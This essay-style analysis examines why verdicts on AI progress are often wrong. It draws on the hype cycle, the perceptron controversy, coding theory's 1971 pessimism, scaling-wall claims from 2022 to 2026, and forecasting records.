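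The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work, estimating that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These estimates imply that only about half of all technologies enter the trough. Cloud computing and solar power grew without a bust, while carbon nanotubes boomed and have yet to recover. AI had slumps in the 1970s and 1990s without reaching the plateau.

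BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that by August 2024 Gartner had placed generative AI past the peak of its hype cycle and heading for the trough. According to Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024), this was because most investments in generative AI had not yet delivered the expected business value. This position doesn't show that the technology will recover or that it has peaked, although optimists could cite the recovery that the hype cycle promises and critics could cite the decline. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that concerns about generative AI had moved from the models' capability to reliability and return on investment. It expects companies to cancel more than 40 per cent of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027, because of cost, unclear value or weak controls. People could easily mistake those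 cancellations for a technical limit, even if models keep improving.

Hype can also affect progress directly. Investors in Britain's railway mania lost money, but the railway companies used the investors' capital to build the network. Telecoms firms laid fibre-optic cable during the internet boom, and the cable outlasted the crash of 2000. If investors lost faith in AI, companies would buy fewer chips, and models would improve more slowly.

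### Two earlier verdicts

In 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such networks could and could not do.

A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold, t. Suppose it has to output yes only when exactly one of two switches is on. With both switches off, the total is 0, so t must be at least 0. With one switch on, the total is that switch's weight, so both weights must exceed t. But then the sum of the weights exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both switches are on, no matter how much data or compute is used to train it.

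Minsky and Papert proved stronger results about perceptrons whose inputs come from fixed detectors, each covering part of an image. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector covers the entire image. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs at least one detector that covers more and more dots as images get larger.

These theorems limit only one design, and adding a second layer solves the switch problem. One unit can detect that at least one switch is on, another that both are on, and a third can answer yes when only the first unit is active. Minsky and Papert knew that networks could have more layers, but they judged that the extension would be "sterile" and called for research to confirm or reject this. Researchers had no widely accepted way to train the inner layers until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and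 Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error.

Popular histories blame Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* for the collapse of neural network research. In the 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert replied that progress had already almost stopped for lack of theory. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that the book's theorems could be interpreted in several ways. In his account, the harshest interpretation became official history as researchers in symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, gained funding and authority. If he is right, such a verdict can be partly self-fulfilling, because a field with less money makes less progress.

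Coding theory, which studies how to send messages reliably over noisy channels, has a limit that does hold for every design. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N can reliably carry up to

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second when the noise is random in the standard way. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000. No code can reliably do better, but Shannon's proof didn't provide a practical code that came close.

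At a 1971 workshop in Florida, which engineers still remember for the slogan "coding is dead", some researchers argued that coding research had little left to offer. One of the best decoding methods of the time required an unmanageable amount of computation above a certain rate, and many engineers treated that rate as the practical limit. On very noisy links, staying below it took about twice the signal power that Shannon's limit required. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which needed only about 12 per cent more power than Shannon's limit. Other researchers then rediscovered a family of codes that Robert Gallager had invented around 1960, when computers were too slow to make much use of them. By 2001 the best of these were within 1 per cent of Shannon's limit in simulations.

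The pessimists of 1971 had a true theorem but underestimated how much practice could still improve within the limit it set. They could calculate how far practice was from that limit, whereas anyone who makes the same claim about language models doesn't know where the limit is.

### Verdicts on scaling since 2022

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He cited Hinton's failed 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, which had led Hinton to say that hospitals should stop training them. Marcus also argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that larger models still made basic errors of understanding. Later that month, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been dividing their compute poorly between model size and training data, and GPT-4 was released a year later. Marcus was wrong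 if he meant that a wall was imminent. His point about errors held up better, since later models also made false statements with confidence.

In a May 2024 Wall Street Journal column, *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam*, Mims (2024) judged that improvement was slowing and that even the best models had fewer uses than people had imagined. Four months later, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. Mims was nearly right about OpenAI's pretraining, which barely improved over the next year, but wrong that progress in the models' abilities was slowing.

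The most influential reports of a slowdown came in November 2024. The Information reported doubts inside OpenAI after its unreleased model Orion fell short of expectations, and within days Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at several companies. The co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a large investment firm, said that adding computing power no longer improved intelligence as much as before. TIME found some support for this in the companies' releases, since Anthropic had updated its medium-sized model, Sonnet, twice but not its largest, Opus, and Google had not updated its largest Gemini model. Marcus said the field had finally "hit a wall", but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall".

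OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its pretraining loss was lower than GPT-4o's, so the larger run had improved the model, though perhaps less than OpenAI had planned. Meanwhile, reasoning models were also improving AI's abilities. According to IT之家, o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, well above GPT-4.5's 137. The reports that Orion had disappointed OpenAI were probably right, but people who concluded that AI had stopped improving were proved wrong within months.

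GPT-5 had a poor reception in August 2025. Altman had compared it to an expert with a doctorate, but on the first day a fault often sent users' questions to a weaker version of the model, and many users were angry that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o. Commentators again asked whether scaling was over. But independent tests showed progress only a little slower than usual. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored about eight points more than o1 had eight months earlier, which is 12 points a year compared with the usual 15. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, in which case it was hardly a test of scaling.

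Confidence returned when Google released Gemini 3 that November. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and said he saw no walls ahead. The model scored well on tests, but Google didn't publish the model's loss or compute, so outsiders could not check his explanation. A week later, Ilya Sutskever predicted that progress would again depend on new ideas. The sharp improvement in OpenAI's pretraining over the following months fits either view.

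On 10 November 2026, a panel of 12 experts published the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which appears every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel found new, high-quality data for scaling was running short and compute for frontier models cost too much. The panel expected the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Twelve days later, OpenAI revealed that its pretraining loss had been falling steeply since early 2026.

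The panel could not have known this, and warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. OpenAI's figures also don't refute what the panel said about data and cost. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. This lends some support to the panel's expectation of smarter algorithms, but counts against the idea that progress had shifted away from pretraining. Constantin's headline was also gloomier than the report. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's 12 main conclusions. The last is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that the next five could be just as surprising.

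### Forecasts that were too high and too low

Optimistic forecasts about AI have a long record of failure. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Mims's column mentions Elon Musk's 2024 forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2025. That year ended without a system that most experts accepted as human-level. Forecasts like these also make ordinary progress look like failure. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI told TIME that people he talked to at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 had expected AI to be writing doctoral theses already.

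Panels of forecasters have more often erred in the other direction, at least on tests of ability. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four tests by the end of June 2022.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7 per cent | 50.3 per cent |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1 per cent | 67.5 per cent |
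| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0 per cent | 75.3 per cent |
| Recognising images altered to mislead the model | 70.4 per cent | 66.6 per cent |

Forecasters made their largest errors on the two tests that depend on language models, underestimating progress on both. They did somewhat better on video and overestimated progress on altered images, so they were not uniformly cautious.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in its 2022 forecasting tournament. AI specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance that a system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records in other fields gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. These results are a reason to distrust confident predictions that test scores will plateau. They are weaker evidence about usefulness,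 where optimists such as Hinton have often been wrong, and no evidence about the floor.

### Why verdicts are so often wrong

Secrecy leaves outsiders with a distorted sample of training results. Companies announce successful models and seldom describe failed training runs, which become public mainly through leaks. OpenAI hesitated to publish its losses because they would show competitors where it stood. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, which looks like a plateau, but the leading companies have stopped reporting theirs, and estimates of training compute have kept rising.

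Product names are another poor guide. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much compute, so people came to expect the same of GPT-5. By late 2025, GPT version numbers had gone from 4 to 5.2 with almost no change in pretraining loss. Small version changes can also lead people to underestimate gains in ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, but their pretraining loss was almost the same, so the gains did not come from bigger pretraining runs.

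Impatience explains part of the pessimism about scaling in November 2024. Sevilla pointed out that GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3, with about a hundred times the compute, and that only 19 months had passed since GPT-4. At fivefold growth a year, compute would have increased about 13 times in 19 months, enough to remove about a third of the reducible loss under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. A second 33-month gap would have ended in December 2025, shortly before OpenAI's losses began to fall steeply. Sevilla also estimated that a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would need up to a million chips, more than any known cluster had, so companies had to build the data centres before anyone could tell whether such a model would disappoint.

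People also confuse different senses of diminishing returns. When journalists asked about the slowdown in 2024, Anthropic said it had seen no deviation from scaling laws. Even if that was true, Orion could have disappointed OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz's founders could have been right that each unit of compute brought less improvement, as the laws predict. Marcus went further, telling TIME that systems were failing to meet predictions based on the laws. To show this, he would have needed Orion's planned and actual losses, which OpenAI had not published.

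The same confusion makes two publications from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI seem to contradict each other. The AI100 panel described constraints on data and compute, while the institute's AI Index concluded earlier in 2026 that "AI capability is not plateauing". Both can be true, because ability can keep rising while data and compute become scarcer. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, quotes the AI Index against critics who expect progress to become slower, harder and more expensive. The rising test scores it cites are fair evidence against a slowdown, but they don't show whether progress is becoming more expensive.

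Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to gain, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't show that their claims are false. Dario Amodei said that if Anthropic could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". Investors who hold AI shares profit from confidence, and Marcus's reputation depends partly on his warnings. TIME noted that Sutskever's belief in a plateau suited his new company, which had less money and computing power than its rivals. Yet OpenAI's figures later showed that pretraining loss had barely moved. Amodei, who had the opposite interest, bet in the same month that scaling would probably continue, and by 2026 loss was falling quickly.

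Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. OpenAI's chart showed a long plateau, which a company would be unlikely to invent to impress investors. The steep fall at the end deserves more caution, because OpenAI is asking the industry to adopt limits based on loss, and the fall makes that proposal look urgent. Companies also have to be careful in documents for investors, who can sue over misleading statements. thezvi reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, warns that its public call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".
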